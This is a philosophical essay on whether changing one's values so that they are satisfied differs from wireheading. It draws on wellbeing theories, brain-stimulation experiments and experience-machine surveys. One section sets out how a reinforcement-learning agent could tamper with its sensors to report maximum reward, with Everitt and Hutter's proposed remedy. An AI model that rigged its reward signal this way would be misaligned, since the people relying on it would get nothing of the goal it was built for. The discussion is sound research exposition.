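# Adjusting One's Values So That They Are Satisfied, and How This Differs from Wireheading

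## What it means for a value to be satisfied

Philosophers use "wellbeing" for whatever is good for a person in itself. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) contrasts it with wealth, which is worth having only for what it brings. On one popular view, a person has wellbeing to the extent that things are as she wants them to be. When they aren't, she can try to change either the world or what she wants.

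The second route, value-adjustment, brings values and facts into agreement by changing the values. The fox in the fable does this when he decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. The most extreme case would be an agent that rewrote all its values so that it wanted exactly the world it already had. Wireheading instead produces pleasure or a reward signal directly, for instance through an electrode in the brain, and leaves the values unchanged.

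If wellbeing is a match between a person's values and the world, it could be raised by changing the values. In *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, Zinke raises this problem for preference utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that maximises the satisfaction of preferences. Ann prefers an apple to a banana, so we would ordinarily give her the apple. But if only the amount of satisfied preference counts, there is nothing wrong with leaving her with the banana and making her prefer it. Nor, on the face of it, is there anything wrong with making a starving man want to die instead of feeding him. John Rawls, whom Zinke quotes, argued that people who cared only about satisfaction would have to be "ready to consider any new convictions and aims", and to give up old loyalties whenever that promised more satisfaction. Changing Ann's taste in fruit seems harmless,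 but making the starving man want to die seems monstrous, and Zinke thinks the real difficulty is to find a principle that separates the acceptable changes from the others.

### Mara and the woodland

Take an invented case. Mara lives in a village below an old woodland. She wants the woodland to stand, she wants her brother to recover from an illness, and she wants to feel at peace. Give the first of these wants a strength of 6, the second 3 and the third 1. A timber company fells the woodland, her brother recovers, and Mara is not at peace. (Ranking trees above a brother may look odd. The numbers record how much she wants each thing, not how much she ought to.)

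Such numbers usually measure a desire's power over action, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009). Other things being equal, the stronger of two desires is the one the agent would act on if she thought she could satisfy only one. Decision theorists can derive ratios from such comparisons. Suppose Mara is indifferent between a certain recovery for her brother and an even chance of saving the woodland. Then the woodland matters twice as much to her as the recovery, so the two can be given the numbers 6 and 3. The unit is arbitrary, and 60, 30 and 10 would do equally well. Behaviour is still only a rough guide to the strength of a desire. A parent does less for a child when sleepy or low, but nobody concludes that the parent wants the child's welfare less.

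### Desires and values

A desire, or want, is an attitude in favour of something being the case, and it is satisfied if that thing is the case. Philosophers disagree about what this attitude is. The most widely held view is that it is a disposition to do whatever one believes will bring the thing about. Others identify it with pleasure when the thing seems to be the case, with the thing's appearing good, or with recurring thoughts in its favour.

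Whether the world matches a desire depends more on what is desired than on what kind of attitude desire is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on desire gives the example of Nora, who wants tea. We can't tell which events would satisfy her until we know whether she wants to have a cup or to drink one, and whether she wants it soon or just someday. Mara's desire is ambiguous in the same way. Replanting will satisfy her in some decades if she wants there to be a woodland above the village, but nothing will satisfy her if she wants those particular trees to be standing.

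People want some things for their own sake and others as a means to something else, and they often want the same thing in both ways. A father may want his daughter to do well for her own sake and also because he would lose sleep if she did badly. If Mara had wanted the woodland only because it blocked the wind, a good fence might have made up for its felling. If she had wanted it only because walking there calmed her, a pill might have done so. But she wants the woodland to stand for its own sake, so no such substitute gives her what she wants.

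A value is a stable, important desire for something for its own sake, which the person uses to guide and judge her life. This definition draws heavily on Tiberius's *How Theories of Well-Being Can Help Us Help*, which describes a woman who values being a parent. She plans time with her child, enjoys that time, minds when she misses the child's ballet recital, and considers how she is doing as a parent when she asks how her life is going. A craving for crisps involves none of this. Tiberius's own notion of a value includes more than desire. According to *Well-Being as Value Fulfillment*, a review of her later book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, it combines desires, feelings and a judgment that the thing is good. A person can have some of these without the others, and someone who judges opera to be important but feels no regret when the opera house closes may not value opera very much.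 Changing a value is therefore harder than dropping a whim, because feelings, motives and judgments all have to change.

All three of Mara's wants are values in this sense. Two are world-directed, meaning their objects are states of the world outside her experience. Her value of being at peace has an experience as its object.

People also have higher-order desires, which are desires about their own desires. Harry Frankfurt, who brought them to philosophers' attention, held that the ability to form them makes a creature a person. A man woken at night by a drunk may want to shout out of the window and also want not to act on that desire. In Zinke's example, a teenager with a terrible voice longs to be a pop star and wants nobody to interfere with that longing. Mara, too, might want to go on caring about the woodland whatever became of it. If so, making her indifferent to the woodland would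 remove that concern and also go against her desire to keep it.

### Satisfied desires and satisfied feelings

The word "satisfied" has two senses. A desire or value is satisfied when its object is the case. Zinke defines a person's preference that *p* as satisfied if and only if *p*, so the person need not know it or feel anything. Felt satisfaction, by contrast, is the pleasant experience of contentment. Two cases from Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, show that either can occur without the other.

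In Parfit's first example, he meets a stranger who has what doctors believe to be a fatal disease, and he strongly wants the stranger to recover. They never meet again, and the stranger later recovers. Parfit's desire is satisfied, but he feels nothing because he hasn't heard about it.

In the second case, by contrast, Parfit strongly wants other people not to deceive him and believes that they don't, but they do. He may be content, but his desire is not satisfied. Tiberius likewise says that most values set standards that a person can fail to meet while sincerely believing that she meets them.

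Neither case settles who is better off. Parfit found it implausible that he himself benefited from the stranger's cure, and he used the story against the theory that every satisfied desire benefits the person who has it. Calling a desire satisfied means that the facts match it, which leaves open whether the match does the person any good.

Mara's desire for her brother to be well is satisfied, even though she is still miserable and doesn't feel satisfied. Her wish for peace is a special case because she is wishing for a feeling, so whatever makes her feel at peace satisfies it.

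### Four responses

Mara could respond to the felling in at least four ways.

- She could change the facts, by getting the hillside replanted.
- She could change the feeling, with a drug that produces peace directly.
- She could change the belief, by moving away and persuading herself that the woodland still stands.
- She could change the values, by ceasing to care about the woodland and coming to want the open hillside that is now there.

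The drug satisfies her desire for peace but not her desire about the woodland. The false belief may also bring her peace, but she would then be content and mistaken, like Parfit among his deceivers. Only replanting and value-adjustment remove the mismatch between what she wants and the state of the woodland, and replanting does so only if a new woodland is the sort of thing she wanted. Zinke notes that one can also change the facts a little and the preferences a little, which is probably what most people do after a loss.

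Still, there is something backwards about value-adjustment. Philosophers since Elizabeth Anscombe have described beliefs and desires as having opposite "directions of fit". A belief is like a statement, which is wrong if it doesn't match the world, while a desire is like an order, which the world meets or fails to meet. Mara's value was like an order to keep the woodland standing, and value-adjustment rewrites that order after the trees have been felled. How strong an objection this is depends on how we understand the comparison, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on desire reports no consensus. On one reading, the world *ought* to conform to our desires, so Mara changes her value when the world is what should change. On another, desires merely *tend to cause* the world to conform to them, so value-adjustment is unusual, but nothing in the nature of desire counts against it.

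### Three theories of wellbeing

Since Parfit, philosophers have usually sorted theories of wellbeing into hedonism, desire-satisfaction theories and objective-list theories. These theories differ on what a feeling is worth and what a match between a person's values and the world is worth, so they also differ on what Mara would gain by changing her values.

Hedonism holds that wellbeing consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. On this view, a match between values and facts matters only so far as it causes pleasant feelings. If the drug and the new values would leave Mara equally contented for equally long, hedonism implies that they are equally good for her.

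Adjusting one's values could affect well-being even under a theory based on feelings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* records the old objection that eating hamburgers, reading Shakespeare and playing water polo share no single feeling of pleasantness. Parfit answers that pleasures share the fact that people want them while having them. He calls this view Preference-Hedonism. Its hard case is Freud, who refused painkillers near the end of his life because he preferred thinking in torment to being confusedly euphoric. On Parfit's view, Freud had the better state of mind because he preferred it. A change in what someone wants to experience could then change how good the experience is for her.

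Objective-list theories hold that certain things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. Parfit's sample list of goods includes knowledge, the development of one's abilities, being a good parent and the awareness of true beauty, and his bad things include being deceived and losing one's liberty. Pleasure may have a place on such a list, but a match between a person's values and the world does not in itself. List theorists think people want not to be deceived because deception is bad for them, which reverses the desire theorist's explanation. If the beauty of the woodland was good for Mara, she does not regain that good by ceasing to want it.

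Critics find this high-handed because it seems to allow that something could be good for a person who neither wants nor enjoys it. Some list theorists reply with a hybrid view, in which the items on the list benefit only people who want or enjoy them. On this view, Mara's new values could let her benefit from a good she had been indifferent to, but satisfying them could not by itself make a bare hillside a good.

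Desire-satisfaction theory holds that a life goes well for someone to the extent that their desires are satisfied. *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (Heathwood, 2014) sets out the simplest form, in which it is good for people to get what they want and bad for them not to, and stronger desires count for more. On this view, what matters is whether the world matches the person's desires, so a feeling matters only if the person wants it.

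Its defenders disagree about which desires count, including whether Mara's desire about the woodland does. Parfit describes a version, the Success Theory, that counts only desires about one's own life. On this theory, if an avalanche kills an exile's child and he never hears of it, the death is not bad *for him*, although he wanted the child to live. But if his children fail because he brought them up badly, that is bad for him, because he wanted to be a successful parent. By the same reasoning, the felling would be bad for Mara if defending the woodland had been her life's work, and perhaps not otherwise. Barrett, in *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem*, proposes that only what people want for their own sake bears on their own welfare. A parent, for example, can want a child to win an award for the child's sake or for the parent's own. So the felling would bear on Mara's welfare only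 if she wanted the woodland to stand for her own sake.

Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, rejects the restriction to desires about one's own life, because a fan who badly wants his team to win surely benefits when it does. He distinguishes being genuinely attracted to a thing from merely being disposed to pursue it. He uses Warren Quinn's example of a man in a strange state that makes him turn on any radio he sees turned off. The man gets what he is after each time, but it does him no good, because nothing about a playing radio appeals to him. Heathwood's test would count Mara's woodland as relevant to her well-being, and the hillside too, provided that her new fondness for it was real.

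So even this stricter theory does not obviously imply that she should keep her current values. *Hidden Desires* (2022) credits this difficulty, called *prudential neutrality*, to Dale Dorsey. If satisfying a present desire and replacing it with a new, satisfied one would yield equal amounts of satisfaction, the theory must count them as equally good. Yet it seems to most people that the desire someone already has should come first. Restoring Mara's woodland would satisfy a desire of strength 6. A new desire of strength 6 for an open hillside would already be satisfied, and the simple theory counts the two as equally good for her.

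## Wireheading: producing pleasure or reward directly

The idea of wireheading goes back to an accidental discovery in a psychology laboratory in the early 1950s. James Olds had put an electrode into a rat's brain and could send current through it by pressing a hand-held button. A National Academy of Sciences memoir of Olds (2024) describes how he let the rat wander about an open field, gave it quarter-second shocks, and noticed that it kept returning to wherever it had received the last one. He and Peter Milner had set out to find the brain systems that control sleep, according to SimpleStudy's *Olds & Milner (1954) Positive Reinforcement Produced by Electrical Stimulation*, a set of revision notes for students.

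### Rats that stimulate themselves

A rat might return to a spot in a field for many reasons, so Olds and Milner ran a better test in which the rats controlled the stimulation themselves. They put each rat in a box with a lever that stimulated its brain when pressed while the current was on. They also measured how much the rat pressed the lever with the current off.

The results appeared in Olds and Milner (1954), *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*. Four of the rats had electrodes in the septal area, deep in the front part of the brain. According to SimpleStudy, these four spent 75 to 92 per cent of their time responding when the current was on, and 6 to 21 per cent when it was off.

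Four animals are not many, but later experiments left little doubt that the effect was real. Some of Olds's rats pressed as often as 5,000 times an hour and went on for 24 hours without rest, according to Macmillan's *Lever pressing for electrical stimulation to the brain*, a textbook caption that cites an article Olds wrote in 1956. *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* describes rats with electrodes in the medial forebrain bundle, a tract of nerve fibres. To reach the lever, they would run uphill over hurdles or put up with shocks to their feet, and some pressed until they dropped. (There is also an unpublished story about a macaque that gripped the switch so hard that the experimenter couldn't prise it loose. An air-force mechanic solved the problem with a motor from an aircraft's landing gear.)

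Psychologists call whatever makes an animal repeat an action a reinforcer. Norgren (2015) recalls in *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain* that reinforcement was central to how psychologists of the time understood learning. They often thought of a reward as relief from an unpleasant drive such as hunger or thirst, according to Berridge (2018) in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, but Olds called his 1956 article *Pleasure centers in the brain*. If he was right, the rats were getting the pleasure of food or sex without either, which is how wireheading is usually pictured. However, the experiments measured the rats' pressing and had no direct measure of what they felt.

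### What the patients did and said

Doctors could ask the few people who had such electrodes what they felt. The most famous is a young man known as B-19, whose psychiatrist, Robert Heath, was trying to make him heterosexual. Scientific American's *Bizarre Brain-Implant Experiment Sought to “Cure” Homosexuality* quotes Heath's counts of how often B-19 stimulated himself with a button that sent current to his septal region: 1,200 times in three hours on one occasion, 1,500 on another and 900 on a third. He protested whenever Heath took the device away. Heath wrote that B-19 reported pleasure, alertness, warmth and sexual arousal.

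The neuroscientists Berridge and Kringelbach (2011) went back to the reports and doubt that B-19 got much pleasure from the current. Heath never quotes him as saying that it felt good. It aroused him without bringing him to orgasm, and it made him want more sex rather than replacing it. The BBC's *The science of addiction* goes further than the evidence supports when it describes B-19 as not seeming to enjoy the experience at all. The lack of a quotation doesn't show that there was no pleasure, and Heath's own summary lists pleasure first. But Heath was hardly a neutral witness, since his treatment seems to have depended on the current being pleasant.

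Another man, who had narcolepsy, had a small stimulator for seventeen weeks that counted how often he stimulated each of several points in his brain. He most often pressed the button for a septal point, according to José Delgado's account in HedWeb's *Toward a Psychocivilized Society*. The man said that this button made him feel "good", as if he were building up to an orgasm, but he could never reach it and often felt impatient and anxious. The button also greatly relieved his narcolepsy, so he would have had a reason to press it even if it had given him no pleasure.

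In *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* (1963), Heath himself concluded from two patients that a high rate of self-stimulation does not always indicate pleasure, because people will also stimulate parts of their brains that often for other reasons.

*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman with an electrode in her thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, who began to stimulate herself compulsively. At worst she did it all day, neglecting her hygiene and her family. The report, as quoted in Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008), adds that she developed an ulcer on the fingertip that turned the dial and often tampered with the device to get a stronger current. When her doctors stimulated her in the clinic, she described erotic sensations mixed with anxiety, and she became so thirsty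 that she drank large amounts throughout the session.

At times she begged for someone to limit her access to the stimulator, but each time she soon demanded it back. This looks like a conflict between an urge and a higher-order desire not to act on it. Neither her pleas nor her descriptions suggest that she had found bliss, though her pleas don't prove that she felt no pleasure, since people also try to ration things they enjoy.

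### Wanting and liking come apart

Kent Berridge explains such cases by separating two brain processes that normally work together. 'Liking' is the pleasure of getting a reward. 'Wanting' is a pull towards a reward, often brief and triggered by a cue. Berridge puts the word in quotation marks because he means something narrower than desire, and he contrasts it with ordinary goal-directed wanting, which rests on what a person remembers and expects. "Urge" is a less confusing word for this pull, since people can feel it towards things they do not, in the ordinary sense, want.

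Rats, apes and human babies all lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, so researchers can estimate how much an animal likes a taste from its face, without making it work for anything. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes rats that had lost 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine, a chemical messenger, in two brain regions involved in reward. These rats never ate, drank or pursued any other reward of their own accord, but they licked their lips as usual when experimenters put a sweet solution into their mouths.

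Stimulating the dopamine system makes rats keener to get food without making them like it more. Reward electrodes, which typically activate the same system, have the same effect. Berridge and Kringelbach report that rats eat more voraciously while the current is on but show no more liking for the food. This doesn't quite settle whether the current itself feels good, because the rats' facial expressions show only how much they like the food. But it does show that a strong urge for something doesn't necessarily mean greater pleasure in it.

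People show the same split between wanting and liking. Patients with Parkinson's disease, who are short of dopamine, can be apathetic about sweet things yet rate a milkshake normally when they taste one. In another experiment that Robinson and Berridge describe, cocaine users could press one button for salt water or another for a dose of cocaine too weak for them to feel. They insisted that both buttons were worthless and that they were trying them equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more. Robinson and Berridge are defending their own theory. They think most specialists in emotion have given up the view that dopamine produces pleasure, but they acknowledge that some prominent addiction researchers still write as if it does.

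So B-19 may have been more like Quinn's man with the radios, who turns on every set he sees and gets nothing out of it, than like a man in ecstasy. The famous experiments may not show the ideal case of "hedonic wireheading", which is producing pleasure itself on demand, but it could still be possible. Berridge and his colleagues have found small "hotspots" in the rat brain, each about a cubic millimetre, where tiny injections of opioids and related chemicals double or triple the signs of liking. Dopamine has no such effect there. But the injections make a sweet taste more pleasant rather than creating pleasure from nothing.

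The real electrodes sometimes changed people's desires. When doctors in Cologne first switched on an electrode in one man's brain, he remarked that he had never visited the city's cathedral and planned to go soon. According to Berridge, he went the day after the operation. A woman with an electrode in another region tried to kiss people and, according to the neurologists who published the report, fell in love with two neurologists. These patients seem to have acquired new desires about the outside world, along with any change in how they felt, whereas an ideal wirehead would get the feeling and keep the same desires.

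### Tampering with a reward signal

A machine can wirehead without feeling anything. In reinforcement learning, the designer gives an agent numerical rewards, and the agent tries to get as much reward as it can. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, imagine an agent that receives 1 for winning at chess and −1 for losing. A moderately intelligent agent will try to win. A sufficiently intelligent one will realise that it can modify its sensors so that they always report the maximum reward. They contrast it with a "utility agent", which scores the state of the chessboard itself. The two agents value an action *a* as follows:

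- reward agent: V(*a*) = Σ B(*s* | *a*) × B(*r* | *s*) × *r*, summed over states *s* and rewards *r*
- utility agent: V(*a*) = Σ B(*s* | *a*) × *u*(*s*), summed over states *s*

Here B(*s* | *a*) is the probability the agent assigns to reaching state *s* if it takes action *a*, B(*r* | *s*) is the probability it assigns to observing reward *r* in that state, and *u*(*s*) is the state's utility. As an invented example, suppose each agent has a 60 per cent chance of winning if it plays and will otherwise lose. Playing is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 to either agent. If the reward agent is sure that it can rig its sensors, tampering is worth 1 to it, so it tampers. The utility agent gains nothing from a false report, because *r* does not appear in its formula. If tampering would make it forfeit the game, tampering is worth −1 to it, so it plays chess.

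Someone has to specify *u*, which is easy enough for chess but hard for a goal like making humans happy. Everitt and Hutter therefore propose an agent that treats rewards as evidence about which utility function is correct. It may take an action only if the rewards it expects to observe afterwards match those it would predict from its beliefs about utility. Rigging its sensors fails this test, because the agent would then expect a reward of 1 whatever was on the board. They prove that such an agent has no incentive to wirehead, but the proof concerns an idealised agent that can find out exactly what probability it assigns to each outcome. Tomasik (2014) argues more loosely that any agent that has goals about the outside world and is clever enough to wirehead should see that wireheading would set those goals back. He calls the argument speculative and adds that he has heard of actual AIs that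 wireheaded themselves.

### A definition

Wireheading is producing pleasure or a reward signal directly, without bringing about the things that normally cause it, such as eating a meal or winning a game. It changes the feeling or signal, but not those causes or the standard by which they count as good or bad, whether that standard is a person's values or the rules for winning a game.

This definition covers only what wireheading does directly. The facts may still change as a side effect, as they did for the woman who neglected her family. A feeling is also a fact, so wireheading can satisfy a desire for that feeling, as the drug would satisfy Mara's desire for peace. The reward agent is a more extreme case because it pursues nothing except the signal. If it rigs its sensors, it succeeds perfectly by its own measure, even though the people who wanted it to win at chess get nothing.

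Deception changes beliefs, which wireheading need not do. Mara can take the drug knowing that the trees are gone. The chess agent need not believe that it has won, since it tampers because it predicts a reward of 1 whatever the position. It would be deceived if it hung a picture of a won game in front of its camera and then mistook the picture for the board. Writers on wireheading often conflate the two. Tomasik counts faked beliefs as a form of wireheading, as if an animal running from a predator could persuade itself that it was relaxing on a beach, and Everitt and Hutter call tampering with the reward "self-delusion". Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that supplies pleasant illusions, combines wireheading with deception.

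## Why pleasure does not satisfy values about the world

If Mara takes the drug, she will feel at peace, but the hillside will still be bare. The argument that the drug does nothing for her value about the woodland runs as follows:

1. Some values are world-directed: their objects lie outside the agent's own experience.
2. A value is satisfied only if its object is in fact the case.
3. Wireheading does not by itself bring about the object of a world-directed value.
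4. Therefore wireheading does not by itself satisfy world-directed values, however good the agent feels.

### The three premises

The second premise is the safest because it only restates what "satisfied" means. It is compatible with the view that what does a person good is *believing* that she has what she wants, since that view is about wellbeing.

The third premise needs the words "by itself". Mara's brother may recover while she is on the drug, but the drug won't have cured him. It might also lift her misery enough for her to go out and replant the hillside, in which case the planting would satisfy her value and the pleasure would only have helped. (There is a freakish exception. A surgeon might want, for its own sake, a current to flow through a certain patient's brain.)

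Most of the dispute is about the first premise. Tomasik (2006), in *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*, describes people who care about something "out there" and would still care even if they weren't around to see it, or could fool themselves into thinking they had achieved it. For example, he wants to reduce suffering, not just feel that he has. Some deep ecologists want nature to stay untouched even where no human will ever see it.

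He also imagines a friend who leaves you alone with her diary, which is marked private, while she showers. If you read it and she never finds out, her experience is the same as if you hadn't, but you have done something she wanted you not to do. Or suppose a dying man tells only you that he wants his fortune to go to his favourite grandson. Tomasik finds it hard to say whether ignoring the wish would wrong the dead man, who can't feel bad about it. But if the money goes elsewhere, what he wanted has not happened.

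### Nozick's machine

Robert Nozick's experience machine is a harder test of the premise, because people who plug in could feel anything they wanted but would give up everything else. *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (Rowland 2017) quotes the version in Nozick's 1974 book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. Neuropsychologists could stimulate your brain so that you would think and feel that you were writing a great novel, making a friend or reading an interesting book, while your body floated in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. Nozick asks whether you should plug in for life, choosing your experiences in advance.

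In 1989 Nozick revised the thought experiment to remove some reasons for not plugging in, in a passage that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* quotes in full. You would forget having plugged in, so knowing that a pleasure was artificial couldn't spoil it. Friendly beings from another galaxy would supply machines to everyone, so nobody would need you to stay behind. If you couldn't think of enough experiences to ask for, you could choose from a library of suggestions.

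Nozick expected most people to refuse, and for decades philosophers treated their refusal as a decisive argument against hedonism. It also bears on the first premise, since a person who turns down better experiences to stay in the real world seems to want something besides experiences.

### What people choose

Most people do refuse Nozick's offer. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers, 2013), 66 of 79 first-year marketing and philosophy students (84 per cent) preferred reality when presented with the 1974 scenario.

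According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, about a third of those who refused to plug in gave reasons that broke the rules of the thought experiment, such as a worry that the machine might fail. Löhr tested philosophers for *The experience machine and the expertise defense* and found that they did little better. They gave answers such as "I cannot ignore my husband and son", although Nozick had told his readers to set such duties aside. These answers make the scenario a poor test of hedonism, but they are rather good evidence for the first premise, because a man who won't plug in because of his son wants his actual son to have a father.

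Felipe De Brigard reversed the question by asking undergraduates with no background in philosophy whether they would leave an experience machine. In his story, as The Chronicle of Higher Education retells it, a man comes to your door, explains that because of a mix-up you have spent your whole life so far in the machine, and offers to unplug you. About 24 students answered each version of the story. When they learned nothing about their real lives, 54 per cent chose reality. When they learned that they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison, 13 per cent did, and when they learned that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco, 50 per cent did.

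De Brigard attributes this to status quo bias, an irrational preference for things to stay as they are. People refuse the machine when they think they are in reality and are reluctant to leave it when they think they are inside. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard 2025) still cites this bias, along with aversion to risk. However, his samples were tiny, and he never tried Nozick's original scenario on the same students. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites only the 13 per cent as evidence of the bias, which is misleading because people would want to stay out of prison even without it. The Monaco result is stronger evidence. As Rowland points out, though, reversing the story makes status quo bias favour the machine rather than removing it.

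Weijers tried to eliminate people's bias towards the life they already have. His students read about a stranger called Boris, who has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality without noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must now choose one for good, and he will not remember choosing. The students were told to ignore the effects on his family and friends and say what would be best for Boris. About 55 per cent of roughly 80 students chose the machine, compared with 16 per cent in Nozick's scenario.

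Status quo bias seems to explain only part of that roughly 40-point difference. Weijers (2019) uses intermediate scenarios to break the difference down in a set of conference slides, *There's No Place Like Home*. Removing distractions from Nozick's story accounts for 16 points, choosing for a stranger for 12, and dividing Boris's past equally between machine and reality for the last 12. An earlier run of the last comparison, with 217 students, also found a 12-point gap. Choosing for a stranger probably weakens status quo bias too, so the bias may explain anything from 12 to 24 of the 40 points. Even so, 45 per cent of students still picked reality for Boris when his life there would be much less enjoyable.

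Weijers became more cautious as the evidence came in. In an earlier paper, *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, he argued that status quo bias best explains why people refuse to enter the experience machine. By 2013 he concluded only that his revised scenario gives no strong evidence for or against theories on which mental states alone matter to wellbeing.

It is also unclear how much of the attachment to the status quo is a bias. Basil Smith, another critic of De Brigard, argued that people may reasonably want to hold on to particular friends and places. In newer surveys, Weijers offered 140 Americans, recruited through the online job marketplace Mechanical Turk, a machine that would simulate enhanced versions of their favourite people, and 42 per cent thought they should accept. He told another 101 that their family and friends had all gone into machines of their own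 and would be out of reach whatever they chose, and 68 per cent of this group thought they should accept.

Weijers takes this to show that reality matters less than people do. But both groups could have had simulated family and friends, and the main difference was whether the real ones were still outside. So it looks as though many of those who refused the first offer wanted the actual people, which is a world-directed value if anything is. (Life outside would also be lonelier in the second version, so some of those who accepted may just have been avoiding an unhappy life.)

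Rowland used another version, in which Boris would be equally happy either way. Of 81 people on Mechanical Turk, 73 said he should choose reality. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the survey had no box for "it makes no difference", which is the answer a hedonist would give. The objection is fair, but people who thought it made no difference should have split about evenly, and only one of the 73 wrote in the explanation that the choice didn't matter. Since Boris gives up no happiness by choosing reality in this version, the result shows that people give reality some weight, but not how much.

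*Nozick's experience machine* (Hindriks and Douven, 2018) provides the most useful comparison for wireheading. In its survey, 29 per cent accepted a machine like Nozick's, but 53 per cent accepted an "experience pill". The pill changes how people feel without giving them a false picture of the world, so it is much closer to Mara's drug than the machine is. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that one shouldn't compare the two scenarios, because the pill no longer sets pleasure against reality. The pill is therefore a poor test of Nozick's argument, but a good way to separate wireheading from deception. People seem to mind the false world more than the unearned pleasure, though some of the difference may arise because pills are more familiar than experience machines.

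Accepting the pill also doesn't show that someone values only pleasure, because she can take it and keep her friends, her work and her woodland. The first premise is only that some values are world-directed, so it doesn't depend on a majority in any of these surveys. It would be true if just a few of the people who refused meant what they said.

### Two hedonist replies

A hedonist can reject the first premise by saying that people want states of the world only for the experiences they bring. The philosopher Matthew Silverstein argued in 2000 that the desire for pleasure lies behind all our other desires, and that this desire moves even people who refuse the machine. On this view, Mara came to want the woodland because it had given her pleasure.

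People who refuse the machine are turning down the more pleasant life, however, so the hedonist has to suppose that they are seeking pleasure without knowing it. It is easier to believe that some of them may refuse only because the thought of the tank is unpleasant, which is also why people put off going to the dentist.

But even if pleasure produced all our desires, it would not follow that pleasure is what we desire. A girl may become fond of her grandfather because he gives her sweets. Years later, after he has stopped giving her sweets, she still wants him to live, and a bag of sweets would not make up for his death. Likewise, Mara may care about the woodland because of her walks there, but she wants the woodland itself to stand.

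The other reply is that although people want more than pleasure, this doesn't tell us what is good for them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that most people want wealth, but it doesn't follow that someone who doesn't care about money is making a mistake. Nozick's supporters can at best argue that the value of reality is the most likely explanation of why so many people want it, and the surveys have led to rival explanations.

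Some philosophers therefore ask how good a life is for the person living it, rather than whether people would choose it. Roger Crisp compares two lives that feel exactly the same from the inside. In one, a person really does write a great novel, make scientific discoveries and love people. The other takes place in a machine. Hedonism implies that the two lives are equally good for the people who live them, which most of us find hard to accept. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer answer that the real life does more for the world, and that we are confusing its moral worth with its value to the person. Eden Lin's version, as summarised in *Freebie Problem* (Weijers and Nicholls 2018), partly answers this objection, because nobody cares about or depends on the man in the machine. But he still doesn't discover anything, and a real novel or discovery could benefit strangers.

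A hedonist can therefore accept the whole numbered argument without giving up hedonism. It shows that wireheading and satisfying one's values are different things, but Mara is worse off for having an unsatisfied value only if satisfaction matters to wellbeing. Desire theorists face a difficulty too, because a minority of people want to plug in, and if satisfied desires are what make a life go well, the machine may be the best place for them.

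### Being aware that a desire is satisfied

Between these positions lies the view that a satisfied desire benefits a person only if she is aware that it is satisfied. Forrester defends it in *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism*. To benefit at a given time from the satisfaction of her desire that *p*, a person must at that time

- be aware that *p*, and
- be aware that she desires that *p*.

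A person can only be aware of what is true, so *p* must be true and she must really desire it. The timing also matters. Suppose you want a friend to get a promotion, and she gets it without telling you. You then fall out so badly that you no longer want it for her, and you hear the news only afterwards. On Forrester's view, you never benefit from the promotion.

The view explains why Parfit gained nothing from the recovery of the stranger he never heard about. Parfit himself suggested counting only desires about one's own life, but this doesn't handle a case from Forrester. An author living under a repressive regime wants above all for his book to be published and read. A friend smuggles it abroad, where it does very well, but the author never finds out. His desire was about his own life, yet he seems to have gained no more than Parfit did.

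Forrester also imagines someone who has excellent but misleading evidence that none of her desires are satisfied, when all of them are. She is miserable every day, yet the simple desire theory seems to imply that her life could not be going better. A desire theorist might answer, as *Hidden Desires* does, that people usually also want to *know* that they have what they want, so her desires aren't all satisfied. Forrester replies with the example of a dog that wants its owner to be home, when the owner is already home but hiding in the bathroom. The dog has no concept of knowledge and so can't want to know anything, but it seems no better off until it finds its owner.

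These cases are less decisive than Forrester takes them to be. The dog, the author and the miserable woman all lack pleasure as well as awareness, so a hedonist can explain them just as easily. Cases of deception separate the two views. Heathwood held in an earlier paper that people benefit if they believe their desire is satisfied. Forrester objects that people could then improve their lives by fooling themselves whenever that was easier than getting what they wanted. On Forrester's view, even a true belief is not enough if it is true by luck.

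The table below shows whether Mara benefits in four situations, considering only her desire about the woodland and, for hedonism, any pleasure involved.

| Situation | Simple desire theory | Belief is enough | Awareness requirement | Hedonism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The woodland stands and she knows it | Yes | Yes | Yes, if nothing else is needed | If it pleases her |
| The woodland stands but she thinks it is gone | Yes | No | No | No |
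| The woodland is gone but she thinks it stands | No | Yes | No | If it pleases her |
| The woodland is gone, she knows it and she takes the drug | No | No | No | Yes |

Wireheading and deception both fail the awareness requirement, because Mara can't be aware of a standing woodland when the woodland is gone. If belief were enough, deception would do more for this desire than the drug would, because deception makes her believe the trees are standing, while the drug leaves her aware that they are gone. Suppose instead that the loggers never came, unknown to Mara, and that she is in Nozick's machine, which shows her a standing woodland. Her belief that the woodland is standing is true, but only by coincidence, so on Forrester's view she still doesn't benefit.

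Her desire for peace meets the awareness requirement, because she can feel that the drug has satisfied it. But its strength is only 1, compared with 6 for her desire about the woodland.

Awareness in Forrester's sense involves consciousness. An advanced computer that knew things without being conscious could not benefit from a satisfied desire, even if it had desires. So if the chess agent that rigs its own reward is not conscious, it would gain no wellbeing from rigging the reward or from winning at chess.

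### An agent that values only its own pleasure

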